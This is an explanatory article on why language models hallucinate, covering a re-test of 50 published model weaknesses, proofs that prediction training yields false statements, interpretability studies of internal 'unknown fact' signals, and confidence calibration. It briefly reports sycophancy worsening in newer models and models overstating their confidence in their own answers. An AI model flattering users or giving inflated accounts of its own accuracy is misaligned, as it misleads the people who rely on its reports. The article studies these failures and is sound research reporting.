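Owen Queen of Stanford University and a colleague checked whether published complaints about language models still hold. Vladimir Gubailovsky describes their study in *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more* (2026), an article in Russian. They chose 50 widely cited behaviours from papers dated late 2022 to late 2025, then gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviours had practically disappeared, on average about 16 months after the first paper to describe them. The newest models almost never cited works that don't exist. However, three weaknesses had worsened, including sycophancy.

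Courts keep finding invented references even though the newest models produce fewer of them. Charlotin's running total of court decisions can only rise, but his quarterly counts fell during 2026. The number of cases also depends on how many people use chatbots for legal work and how many of them don't check the citations. If a new model invented half as many cases per filing but three times as many people relied on it, fake citations would rise by half. The Stanford result describes the newest models, and many people use older ones. Courts are also slow, so a 2026 decision may concern a document written with a 2025 model.

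There is also reason to doubt that models have nearly stopped making things up. The study reused prompts from well-known papers, which developers have read and which may be in the training data of later models. A model can stop failing on those prompts and still fail on similar ones. Churilov found little change since 2024 in how often models invent package names. The models in that test are older than the newest ones in the Stanford study, so the rate may have fallen since, but a model can get better at citing references without getting better at naming packages.

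Much of the published evidence on error rates is out of date when it appears. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 15.6 months old when the results came out online. The weaknesses that disappeared in the Stanford study had lasted about that long. In 2026 about 69% of the publications tested models that were at least a year old. Preprints, which researchers post before a journal accepts them, tend to test newer models. In 2024 the median model was 226 days old in preprints and 504 days old in journal articles. Readers should therefore check which model was tested, and its release date, before relying on a quoted error rate.

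## Why prediction training produces errors even from flawless data

Developers can reduce some factual errors by removing falsehoods from the training text, but a model can also learn to produce falsehoods from text that contains none. Kalai and colleagues proved this in a 2025 preprint, published in *Nature* in 2026. They showed that a model trained on prediction will write false statements of any kind that it can't tell apart from true ones, and they worked out a minimum rate at which this happens.

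Other researchers have published proofs of a stronger claim, that no language model can avoid hallucination. Those proofs are mathematically correct, but they rest on assumptions that a real product doesn't have to meet.

### From writing statements to recognising them

The argument starts with the set of all plausible texts that a model might produce, leaving out gibberish. Each text is either valid or an error. V is the set of valid texts, E is the set of errors, and |V| and |E| are their sizes. For hallucination, E contains every plausible text with at least one falsehood, while "I don't know" counts as valid. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a text in E. By assumption, the training text contains no errors.

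Kalai and colleagues then introduce a separate task called "Is It Valid?", or IIV, in which a program labels one text at a time as valid or an error. Half of the texts come from the same source as the training text, so they are all valid. The other half are errors drawn from E, each equally likely. The misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the share of texts that the program labels wrongly. Tossing a coin for each label would give a rate of 50%.

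Any language model can do this labelling, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. (A model that produced only errors, and spread its output evenly among them, would give each one a probability of exactly 1/|E|.) The theorem connects the model's labelling to its writing:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

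The model's error rate is therefore at least twice its misclassification rate, minus two corrections. One correction, |V|/|E|, is small when wrong answers far outnumber valid responses. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so this correction is 2/364, or about 0.5%.

The other correction, δ (delta), measures how far the model's output departs from the training text. A text counts as familiar if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and δ is the difference between the share of the training text that is familiar and the share of the model's output that is familiar.

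Suppose, for example, that the only valid text is one person's correct birthday and the model knows nothing about it. The model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date an error. It is wrong only about the valid examples, which are half of the total, so err_iiv is 50%. No text is familiar, so δ is zero. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

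### Why the bound holds

The proof treats familiar and unfamiliar texts separately. Among familiar texts, the labelling mistakes are errors labelled as valid. Errors make up half of the labelling task and are all equally likely, so each appears with probability 1/(2|E|). The model generates each of these familiar errors with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as large. Familiar errors therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

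Among unfamiliar texts, the labelling mistakes are valid texts labelled as errors. Valid texts make up half of the labelling task, so doubling this part of err_iiv gives the share of the source text that is unfamiliar. The unfamiliar share of the model's own output differs from this by at most δ. Very little of that unfamiliar output can be valid, because there are at most |V| valid texts, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of the output. The rest of the unfamiliar output consists of errors. Adding the results for familiar and unfamiliar texts gives the theorem.

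The second half of the proof gives the main reason that prediction training leads to falsehoods. People constantly write down facts that the model has no way to determine, and a model that imitates their writing well makes statements of that kind just as often. It can produce plausible statements, but it has no basis for choosing the true ones, and most of the candidates are false.

The theorem covers any system that fits its output to the distribution of a body of text, whether or not it produces one word at a time. OpenAI's 2025 preprint points out that human speakers also produce one word at a time. A particular design can still add errors of its own.

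### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The bound gives no useful minimum error rate when δ is large. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but its output looks nothing like the training text, so its δ is close to 1. A model that only repeats passages from its flawless training text also makes no errors, and its δ equals the share of the source text that was not in its training text.

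Both are terrible at prediction. The copying model gives every new passage a probability of zero, which makes the logarithmic training penalty infinite.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Suppose that 70% of the source text is familiar to the model but only 60% of its output is. Slightly raising the probability of all familiar texts, and lowering the rest to compensate, would reduce the average penalty. If we multiply the probability of every familiar text by a factor s and rescale so that the total is still 1, the slope of the average penalty at s = 1 is the model's familiar share minus the source's, here −0.1. The size of that slope is δ, so if δ isn't zero, training hasn't reached a minimum. This assumes that the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, which is a weak requirement for a large network.

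OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 also provide some evidence from practice. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after reinforcement learning. The tests measured a kind of calibration related to δ, but not δ itself.

The difference matters when reading the *Nature* paper, which concludes that models trained not to hallucinate "should be poorly calibrated". Calibration here means that the model's output resembles the training text. A model could be extremely well calibrated in the usual sense, with its confidence matching its accuracy, and still have a large δ. For example, it might perfectly estimate its chance of knowing each birthday, and say "I don't know" far more often than people do in writing.

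### Facts that follow no pattern

The theorem turns a question about false statements into one about classification, which statisticians have studied for decades. Misclassification is rare when the data contains a pattern the model can learn. Base models seldom misspell words, for instance, because the rules of spelling recur throughout the training text.

Some errors occur because the model is a poor fit for the task. In the 1980s and 1990s, many language models were trigram models, which predict each word from the two words before it. Such a model completes both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" using only the words "out of", so it can't match "her mind" to the first and "his mind" to the second. If the two beginnings are equally common, it must get at least half of the completions wrong. A better model, which also uses the first word, can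 avoid these errors.

Letter counting is a more recent example. OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it returned 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so most of the letters don't appear separately in its input. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and gets the correct answer, 1.

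Birthdays are different, because no improvement in the model can recover a date that the training text doesn't contain and that follows from nothing else. Kalai and colleagues analyse an idealised version of such facts. Every question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. Each training example either gives the correct answer to a question or abstains. A question is a singleton if exactly one training example answers it, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. For any training method, with a probability of at least 99%:

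err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and ln is the natural logarithm. The term containing N allows for bad luck in the sampling of training examples.

The theorem uses the singleton rate to estimate how much the model has never seen. It doesn't imply that models get singletons wrong, since a model can memorise a fact that it saw once. The method goes back to Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear in the notebook only once. The chance that the next bird will be of a new species is then about 20%. This is because if one record is removed at random, the chance that its species doesn't appear among the other 99 is exactly the share of singletons, 20%, and the next bird is in nearly the same position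 as the removed one. Statisticians call the probability of seeing something new the missing mass.

The rest of the proof, in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues, relies on the fact that an answer that never appeared in training can't have influenced the model. The proof can therefore treat the answer as if it were chosen after training finished. The model then has no basis for telling the true date from a random wrong one, so any rule it uses to label them will be wrong half the time on average. Doubling that 50% gives the whole missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

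For birthdays, min|E| is 364. Kalai and colleagues use a singleton rate of 20% as an illustration, not a measurement. At that rate, the bound depends on N as follows.

| Training examples (N) | Allowance for sampling luck | Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9% | no useful bound |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 0.5% | 18.9% |

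The popular summary, that a base model gets at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% are singletons, is therefore an approximation for very large datasets. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8%. This smaller figure reflects a weaker guarantee, so the model's actual error rate could be higher.

Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound is close to the best possible. They describe a method that memorises every answer in the training data. On questions it has never seen answered, it abstains as often as the source text does and otherwise picks a date at random. This method has a δ of zero. With 100 million examples and the same singleton rate, its error rate is at most about 20.1%, again with probability at least 99%. The lowest error rate possible without departing from the training text is therefore between 18.0% and 20.1%.

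Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't solve the problem, because the theorem already covers text that includes them. Writers say "I don't know" when they lack the answer themselves, which has little to do with whether a model can answer correctly. A model that imitates them therefore says it at the wrong times.

More text may not solve the problem either. Kalai and Vempala presented the first version of the theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which dealt with free-running text, without questions or abstentions. They noted that in many natural collections a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. Their examples of these singletons include an unremarkable detail from the minutes of a public meeting and a post about who ate what for lunch, where and why. If half of all such lunch posts report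 something found nowhere else, then about half of the lunches that a base model describes should be made up. Developers also remove duplicates from training text, which can turn repeated facts into singletons.

This earlier theorem needed the extra assumptions that each document contains at most one fact, that false candidates greatly outnumber true ones, and that no unseen candidate is much more likely than the others. The last assumption is the most important. It fails, for example, when someone eats the same sandwich at the same café every day, because a model can learn the habit and guess correctly about days it never read about.

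### Experiments with small models

The singleton rate of a web-sized collection is hard to measure because the same fact can appear in many different wordings. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, avoided this problem by building their own training data from film facts in the database IMDb. Each fact listed an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and they repeated some facts more than others to control the singleton rate. They then trained simple models that predict each item from the one before it.

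As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the models' output rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The experiment supports the direction of the relationship. The false share rose about half as much as the singleton rate, which the theorem's inequality allows because it subtracts the models' departure from the true distribution, and that departure also grew.

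Miao and Kearns also trained four small neural language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies. Again, data with fewer singletons led to fewer hallucinations. Their paper was the first test of Kalai and Vempala's theorem. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it, but Miao and Kearns designed and ran the experiments.

They also tried increasing the models' miscalibration. Late in training, they repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times each. This cut hallucinations by roughly 40% in the smallest T5 model. The method is less promising for chatbots, because in the GPT-2 models, whose basic design is closer to that of today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucinations and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%.

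The 40% also applies to biographies that the model wrote freely, where it can avoid mistakes by repeating the facts it saw most often in training. When Miao and Kearns asked for a particular person's details, accuracy stayed about the same as before the repetition, while ordinary training continued to improve it slowly. The repetition would therefore do little for someone who asks a chatbot for one person's birthday.

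### The problem of invented references

The singleton theorem does not explain why models invented academic references so often that the error became notorious. Models seldom get the capital of a country wrong, as one would expect for facts that appear many times in the training text. They should be fairly reliable on academic references for the same reason. Authors want readers to find their work, so a paper's title tends to appear on a personal web page, in a CV, in several indexes and in other papers. Kalai and Vempala concluded that it was not statistically necessary for models to invent references, apart perhaps from very recent ones.

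This doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum amount of error. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor models could be to blame, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Kalai and Vempala also mention limited capacity, since the network's weights must hold many other kinds of information. If either explanation is right, missing facts were never the main cause of the best-known hallucinations. This would fit the Stanford study of 50 published weaknesses, in which the newest models had almost stopped citing works that don't exist. That improvement is easier to understand if the training text already contained the necessary information.

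### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala wrote that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue that it is, using computability theory, the study of what computer programs can and can't do. They imagine a "ground truth" function that assigns exactly one correct output to every input. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it differs from that function on at least one input.

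The proof uses a method that Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. It starts with a list of all models at all stages of training and a list of all possible inputs. It then constructs a truth function that disagrees with the first model on the first input, the second model on the second input, and so on, so every model is wrong about at least one input. With a small change, the construction makes every model wrong about infinitely many inputs.

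The proof works by choosing the truth after the models' answers are fixed, so that it contradicts them. This shows that any model would be wrong under some possible set of facts, but not that it is wrong about the actual world, where the facts weren't chosen to contradict it. To apply the result to the real world, Xu and colleagues call their formal world a part of it, but we can infer little about how a model answers the questions people ask from the existence of some function it gets wrong.

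The argument matters more in practice for tasks that are too large. There are more than a quadrillion sequences of 50 letters that use only A and B, and no existing model could list them all. A model could reply that the list is too long, but that reply would be a hallucination under the paper's definition, because each input has only one correct output, which here is the full list.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering, and that their theorem for all computable models doesn't apply when a system also receives outside information, such as from a database or search engine. They also say their work doesn't explain hallucinations on problems that models can solve, which include most of the errors in court filings and chatbot conversations.

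*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) accepts the theorem but denies that it matters in practice. Infinitely many inputs can still be a vanishingly small share of what people type. A model that failed only on questions longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many inputs, and hardly anyone would notice. Suzuki and colleagues say that another proof of inevitability, which relies on the fact that no method can predict for every program whether it will eventually stop, is essentially the same kind of argument.

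### Saying only true things, or everything that is true

In a separate line of research, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study whether a system can learn to produce new valid statements from examples alone. Their paper, *Language Generation in the Limit*, treats the problem as a game. An adversary secretly picks a "language", meaning any infinite set of strings, from a list of candidates that may itself be infinite. The adversary then reveals the strings in the set one at a time, so that each eventually appears. After each one, an algorithm must produce a string that belongs to the set and has not yet appeared, without ever being told whether its answers are right.

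This paper's main theorem is that for every such list of candidates, there is an algorithm that makes only finitely many mistakes and then produces valid new strings forever. This is a positive result, although people sometimes cite the paper as evidence that hallucination can't be avoided. It is also surprising, because Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown that for most lists it is impossible to work out which set the adversary chose.

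The algorithm succeeds by giving cautious answers. Suppose the candidates are all whole numbers, the even numbers, the multiples of 4, the multiples of 8, and so on, and the adversary has revealed 8, 16 and 24. The number 32 is a safe answer because it belongs to every candidate that fits these examples, while 10 is risky because it is not a multiple of 4 or 8. More generally, as *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains, the algorithm keeps a sequence of candidates that fit the examples, each contained in the one before, and draws its answers from far down the sequence. Once the true set is in the sequence, every later candidate is a subset of it, so answers drawn from those candidates are safe.

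With more complicated lists, the algorithm can never confirm that it has found the true set, so it may lose variety by drawing its output from smaller and smaller parts of that set. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a better algorithm could avoid this loss.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) showed that for most lists of candidates, no training method can achieve both consistency and breadth with a large class of models, including those that predict the next token. Consistency means that the model eventually produces nothing outside the true set, and breadth means that it eventually can produce every string in the set that it hasn't seen.

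One of the two assumptions behind this result is that the model learns only from valid examples. If it also receives invalid strings labelled as invalid, consistency with breadth becomes possible for every countable list. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback in post-training may therefore be important for reducing hallucination. But their theorem assumes unlimited examples, so it doesn't show how much feedback a real model would need.

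The other assumption is that a model must have complete breadth. A useful assistant doesn't have to be able to state every truth, and people want it to leave out those it has no evidence for. The consistency requirement is just as strict, because a model fails it by giving even one false string a probability above zero. Kalai and Vempala observe that common language models give every string some positive probability, so what matters is how often they produce false ones.

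OpenAI's preprint gives a counterexample to all claims that hallucination is inevitable. It describes a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for sums like 3 + 8, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, this system never hallucinates. The argument of Xu and colleagues does not apply because abstention is treated as acceptable, and that of Kalavasis and colleagues does not apply because the system gives up breadth. The bound from the *Nature* paper does not force the system to make errors either, since its output is nothing like ordinary text and δ is very large.

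The reply refutes the claim that every possible language system must hallucinate, but the example, like a model that always abstains, answers too few questions to replace a chatbot. The proof by Kalavasis and colleagues at least identifies something a system may have to give up to avoid falsehoods. None of these results establishes how much a useful assistant would have to give up.

### What follows for assistants that people use

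The bound err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ holds for every language model, including a finished assistant. But we have reason to expect a small δ only from pretraining. Post-training rewards something other than matching the source text, so developers can use it to make δ as large as they like. When δ is large, the bound allows an assistant to make few errors or none.

The birthday example shows how large the change must be. With 100 million training examples and a singleton rate of 20%, an assistant that never gives a wrong date must have a δ of at least 18%. It could reach that level by saying "I don't know" much more often than people do when they write about birthdays, and no theorem rules this out. Between late 2025 and September 2026, wrong answers from Google's models fell sharply while accuracy changed little, which is the kind of improvement one would expect if a developer had made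 its models say "I don't know" more often.

The singleton theorem assumes that the model can draw only on its training examples, so it sets no minimum error rate for a system that can search for the date before answering.

The theorems also give no maximum error rate. Real training text contains falsehoods, people ask questions that differ from anything in it, and a model can fail to use facts it has seen many times. An assistant could therefore make far more errors than the bound requires, and developers can't use the bound to excuse the extra errors. Guessing survives post-training partly because of how developers score their models, which is a matter of incentives rather than statistics.

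To abstain on the right questions, an assistant needs some way to distinguish the facts it has learned from those it hasn't. The memorising method in Kalai and colleagues' proof keeps an exact record of every question it has seen answered, so it could easily decline the rest. A neural network has only its weights. Whether they contain a usable sign that a fact is missing depends on how networks store facts, which the theorems don't address.

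## How a model stores facts and registers that it lacks one

A language model stores a fact, such as the capital of Texas, as a pattern across many weights rather than as an entry that a programmer could look up and correct. Recalling the fact takes a suitable prompt. The computation that recalls facts can also produce a signal that there is nothing to recall, and researchers have found such signals in more than a dozen models. In principle, a model could decline to answer when this signal appears, so information it already has should be enough to prevent some false answers. But the signal is often weak, and models frequently answer despite it.

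### How a model recalls a fact

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer has a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token in its input, and its layers update these numbers one after another. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms the information at each token separately. The final activations at the last token determine the probabilities for the next token.

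Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced these steps in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Single units inside a model usually play several unrelated roles, so the researchers built a substitute for the MLPs out of 30 million "features", units that tend to respond to one recognisable concept. They gave the model "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" likely. To check this, the researchers replaced the Texas activity in the original model with activity for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

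In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that Google's Gemma 2 models process names in a similar way. Early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads extract an attribute, such as when a basketball player was born, from that token and move it to the end of the prompt, where the answer will begin.

Recall therefore runs from the name to the attribute, and it often fails in the other direction. Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse in a 2023 paper. GPT-4 could answer questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time, but it could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. Most text mentions Cruise first and his mother second, and training on that text makes her name more likely after his without making his much more likely after hers. Models that the researchers trained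 on invented facts failed in the same way, and larger models did no better. The problem is in recall rather than logic, because a model can usually reverse a fact that appears in its prompt.

### What limits the store

Each passage changes the weights only slightly, so a model usually needs to see a fact repeatedly before it can recall it. The amount a model can store is also limited. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on controlled sets of facts and found that the models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, or adjustable weight. Specifying one birthday out of 365 takes about 8.5 bits, which would fill a little over four parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

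Real training text is much messier than those controlled sets. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, but also a 2024 study by Lu and colleagues, who calculated that memorising every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. In that study, capacity grew in proportion to model size. The 2-bit figure therefore better describes what a model can achieve under good conditions than what a chatbot will remember.

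Larger models can store more facts, and the best of the newer ones recall more, as the rise in top accuracy on AA-Omniscience suggests. But larger models still have a cutoff date because their weights stop changing when training ends, and newer models only move that date forward.

A model can give a wrong answer even when it has stored the right fact. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) re-asked questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had got wrong, varying the wording, the instructions and the amount of randomness without adding hints. For 62% of the wrong answers, at least one variation produced the right answer, which suggests that the fact was in the weights but the model had failed to retrieve it with the original wording. For another 36%, the models answered wrongly every time and never expressed doubt.

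The 62% is probably too high. For the typical question that a model could sometimes answer, the model answered only about 13% to 17% of the rewordings correctly, so some of those successes may have been lucky guesses. But the 36% is an upper limit on the facts that were out of reach, since one more rewording could always succeed. Either way, a large share of errors in these two small models came from unreliable recall, which more training text would not necessarily fix.

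### The "can't answer" circuit

A base model has little to stop it from guessing when it lacks a fact. When Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku continue the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it produced "Pickleball". When they asked the question in a chat format, it produced an apology for finding no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

They traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to the chat format activate this group, so the model appears to decline any user's question by default. Features for unfamiliar names activate it further. The name of someone the model has learned a lot about, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and allow the model to answer.

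The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they turned up the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they turned the same features down during the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

The circuit can misfire when a name is familiar but the fact is missing, because it can respond to the name rather than to the particular fact the question requires. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model offered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. Karpathy's name had activated several of the "known" features, though more weakly than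 Jordan's. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model also declined to name a Karpathy paper.

This is a detailed account of a few prompts in one model. The tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the team had to change the features by very large amounts to affect the answer. Turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question. So the circuit is probably real, but other parts of the model must contribute to the decision.

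Broader evidence also suggests that models treat a subject's fame as a sign that they know the answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with the subject's fame and with whether the model had previously answered the same question correctly. GPT-4o's confidence correlated at 0.31 with fame and 0.21 with correctness, and Gemini showed a similar gap. For Claude, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.38 and 0.39. Among obscure subjects, knowing the fact explained only about 2% of the variation in confidence across the models.

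The same weakness matters for facts that change after the cutoff date. Ferrando and colleagues tested their models on the titles of 283 songs released after training and found that the internal signal for unknown names responded more often, as it should. But a welfare benefit keeps its familiar name when its rate changes, which may be why chatbots in Full Fact's test presented old figures as current.

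### Turning the signal up and down

Ferrando and colleagues studied the signal for known and unknown names more systematically. They asked the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched the activations for directions, meaning particular combinations of numbers, that appeared for one group and not the other. They found directions that distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories, mostly in the middle layers.

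Adding the "unknown" direction to the activations made the smaller model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. When the researchers altered the weights so that no component could write in that direction, refusals fell sharply. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent details about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

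The "unknown" direction works partly by reducing attention to the name. The attention heads that extract attributes normally attend more to a known name than to an unknown one. Adding the direction made them attend less, even to a known name, so it interferes with recall as well as prompting a refusal.

A model can recognise a name and still get facts about it wrong. In a separate test on an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues looked for activity that separated correct answers from wrong ones, leaving out questions that the model declined. The best feature they found, which also responds to ordinary text about undisclosed or uncertain information, had an AUROC of 0.73. This means that, given one wrong answer and one correct answer picked at random, a detector using the feature has a 73% chance of ranking the wrong one as more likely to be an error. Guessing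 would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1, so the feature contains useful information but would mislabel many answers.

### Why a model answers anyway

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied why a model answers a question even when it computes a sign that it can't. They tested ten chat models from five families, with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, on questions with no definite answer, reading questions whose passage lacks the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed. They also included answerable questions for comparison.

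For each question, before the model produced a word, they measured how strongly it favoured answering. They took the score of the most likely token that could begin an answer and subtracted the score of the most likely token that could begin a reply such as "I don't know". A positive difference means that the model favours answering, and the sign of the difference matched what the model went on to do 97.6% of the time.

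The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst. The models had information about which questions were unanswerable but leaned towards answering some of them anyway.

To find the components responsible, the researchers fitted every attention head and MLP with an adjustable gate and trained the gates to make the model answer when it should and abstain when it should. They then applied pressure to open all the gates, and separately to close them all. The components that mattered, about 5% of the total in the typical model, were those whose gates resisted this pressure. Components that push the model toward answering tended to sit in earlier layers. Those that push it toward abstaining came later and often failed to reverse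 the bias toward answering that had already built up.

Simply strengthening the later components is a poor fix. Amplifying them up to threefold cut the rate of answering unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the rate of declining answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even amplifying them a thousandfold did not eliminate answers to unanswerable questions. The components' roles are also less directly opposed than this description suggests. Removing the components that favour answering made the models answer more of the questions they had previously declined, apparently because those components help to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

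A separate classifier made better use of the same information. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to read the activity of 16 to 64 of these components and decide whether the model should answer. It made the right decision 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own margin, and it cut the rate of declining answerable questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. On two sets of questions that it hadn't trained on, its average gain over the margin was smaller, at 6.9 points. At least some of these errors are therefore avoidable with information already inside the model. (Developers can also train the model itself to act on such information.)

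The study tested only questions that nobody could answer from the material available, not answerable questions that a model gets wrong, such as a request for someone's published birthday. Its results also seem to conflict with the work on Claude, where declining was the default, because these smaller models first built up a tendency to answer. The two studies used different models, questions and methods, so both accounts may be correct. If so, training can change the default.

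### Asking a model how sure it is

The simplest way to look for a signal that a model lacks a fact is to ask the model. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested two ways of doing this on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the first, the model answered a question, then saw the question and its answer again and gave a probability that the answer was true, which they called P(True). In the second, they trained the model to predict from the question alone how often its answers would be correct, which they called P(IK), for "I know".

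Larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions when they could see lettered options, and better at judging their own answers. P(IK) rose when the researchers added a document containing relevant information. Models also predicted their own success slightly better than that of another model of similar ability, which suggests that their predictions reflected more than how hard a question looks.

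P(IK) was much less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. After training on trivia alone, it still helped identify which mathematics and programming questions the model would get right, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. The researchers also noticed that models tended to rate their own answers as more plausible than they should.

That bias has persisted. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presented the same answers to models either as the user's or as the model's own. For one group of wrong answers, models put the probability of being correct close to zero when the answer was presented as the user's, but as high as 60% when it was presented as their own. Confidence generally had little relationship to accuracy.

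How closely a leading model's confidence matches its accuracy varies by developer. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence after answering questions using tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated under normal conditions and somewhat overconfident when the researchers buried the relevant evidence among other material.

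The gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy can be far larger on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 62%, and it settled about 10%. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, was 0.351, where lower is better. Answering "10%" for every conjecture would have scored about 0.09. A calibrated forecaster's estimates would remain accurate for any group of problems picked on the basis of those estimates, so letting the model choose the conjectures doesn't explain the gap.

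Small models do badly on easier work too. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. They scored these decisions by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising solvable and unsolvable problems and has a maximum of 1. Without special training, Alibaba's Qwen3 models scored between 0.42 and 0.53, and the 14-billion-parameter version did no better than the 1.7-billion-parameter one. OLMo2 models, from another family, scored between 0.54 and 0.74. This kind of self-assessment didn't improve reliably with size, unlike calibration in the 2022 tests.

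### Measuring disagreement with semantic entropy

Another approach ignores what a model says about its confidence and looks at how much its answers vary. A plain comparison of wording would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping answers with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. The semantic entropy is then

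H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose we ask a model for someone's birthday ten times.

| Ten answers to a birthday question | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All give the same date | 0 |
| Five give one date, three a second and two a third | 1.03 |
| All give different dates | 2.30 |

For the middle row, the sum is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61, or about 1.03. A high value means the model may be making up its answer. In Farquhar and colleagues' example, a model asked several times which protein a cancer drug targets sometimes gave the right variant and sometimes a wrong one.

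They tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models. Its average AUROC for spotting wrong answers was 0.79, compared with about 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording. It needed no labelled examples of errors, but it could raise false alarms. For example, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as conflicting answers about when a television service launched.

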